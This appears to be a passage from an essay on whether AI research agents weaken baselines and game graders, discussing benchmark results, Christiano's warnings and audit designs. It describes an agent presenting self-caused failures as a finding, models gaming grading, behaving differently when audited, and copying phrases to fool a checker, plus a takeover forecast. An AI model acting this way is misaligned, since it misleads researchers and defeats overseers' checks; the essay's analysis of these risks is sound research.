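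One of Astra's mistakes could easily have ruined a baseline. While running a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. If a rival method that is right 70 per cent of the time lost 22 per cent of its answers this way, it would score about 55 per cent, and an equally accurate new method without the limit would appear to lead by 15 points. The mistake looks like a lack of skill, but Astra also had little reason to check its settings because the failures looked like a useful finding.

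The November round covered six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two nearly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

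Relying on first attempts has mixed effects on a comparison. An agent that keeps its first result can't pick the luckiest of 20, but it will also keep the first version of the baseline that runs. An agent's preference for its own output is worse, because the agent decides when a competing method has had a fair trial. If it already thinks its own work is better, a poor score for the competing method will seem correct to it.

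Epoch's tasks cover much more than machine-learning papers, so the scores are weak evidence of how often agents weaken baselines. They do show that an agent can score well on a benchmark and still have poor research judgment. Other work suggests that basic errors decline first. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that, in a test of long office projects, weaker models failed at basic execution and the kinds of error changed as models improved. The best model in that test, Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3 per cent of tasks.

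### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he argued that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He added that models can detect when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator seems to want (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

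*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano's main conclusion, that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. The forecast needs many further assumptions, but the first step of the argument applies directly to research agents. A grader can reward only what it detects, so if a paper with a hidden flaw scores higher than an honest one, training will favour the flaw, whether or not anybody intended it. As agents become better at research than their graders, the graders will miss more of their flaws. An agent that recognizes an audit can also behave well during it and return to its usual habits afterwards.

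### The case for training and checking integrity

The opposing view is that the score can include integrity. Checking whether a number came from the right run is much easier than judging whether an idea is good, and it doesn't require a grader as clever as the agent. *Into the Unknown* recommends training methods that encourage stricter self-checking. Astra's papers already passed nearly all the integrity items.

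A loophole can be easy to close once somebody has found it. Mercor (2026), a company that builds tests for AI agents, noticed models giving many answers so that one might match the marking scheme. It told the models not to do this and introduced a new judge that gives such answers no credit. The company says this reduced the effect on its rankings.

Resource-intensive checks need not cover every paper. If a separate team re-tunes the baselines in a random one out of ten papers, an agent no longer benefits on average from inflating a margin by one point once a paper that gets caught loses more than ten points. But the penalty has to apply only when the re-tuned margin is clearly smaller than the reported one, or it will also punish honest agents for bad luck.

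With this approach, agents can learn to satisfy the check itself. An agent trained to pass the word-matching checker built by Alfaqeeh and colleagues could copy phrases from the paper into its file labels and earn more certificates without getting any more numbers right. Developers would need to keep some checks out of training to see whether accuracy had improved.

Christiano partly agrees with the optimists about the near future. In an interview summarized in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacks to help for the next few generations of models. He doubts they will be enough for superintelligence, and he doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping it under control. For research papers, the near-term disagreement is mostly about flaws that are hard to check. Misattributed numbers should become rare fairly soon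 because auditors can trace them in the logs, but weak baselines could last much longer.

### Observations that would favour each forecast

| What newer agents do | Forecast it would favour |
|---|---|
| They make fewer errors, and those that remain hurt their papers as often as they help | Better skill will remove most of the flaws |
| They make fewer errors, but most of those that remain flatter their own methods | Optimization pressure or one-sided checking will persist |
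| Their numbers trace to the right runs, but a separate team can still raise their baselines as much as before | Flaws will move to what the grader does not check |
| They stay accurate when the task leaves out the rules of conduct and gives no sign of an audit | Training for integrity will carry over to ordinary use |

A developer could test the forecasts more directly by training three copies of one model. The first would be rewarded with a reviewer's score for each manuscript, and the second with the same score minus a penalty for baseline shortfall. The third would get no further training. All three would then write papers on the same questions, and a separate team would measure baseline shortfall in those papers, along with selection from lucky runs, which neither reward penalizes. If the second copy had better baselines than the first but selected more lucky runs, the penalty would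 have replaced one way of inflating comparisons with another. If it improved on both, the training would have taught it something more general than avoiding one penalty.
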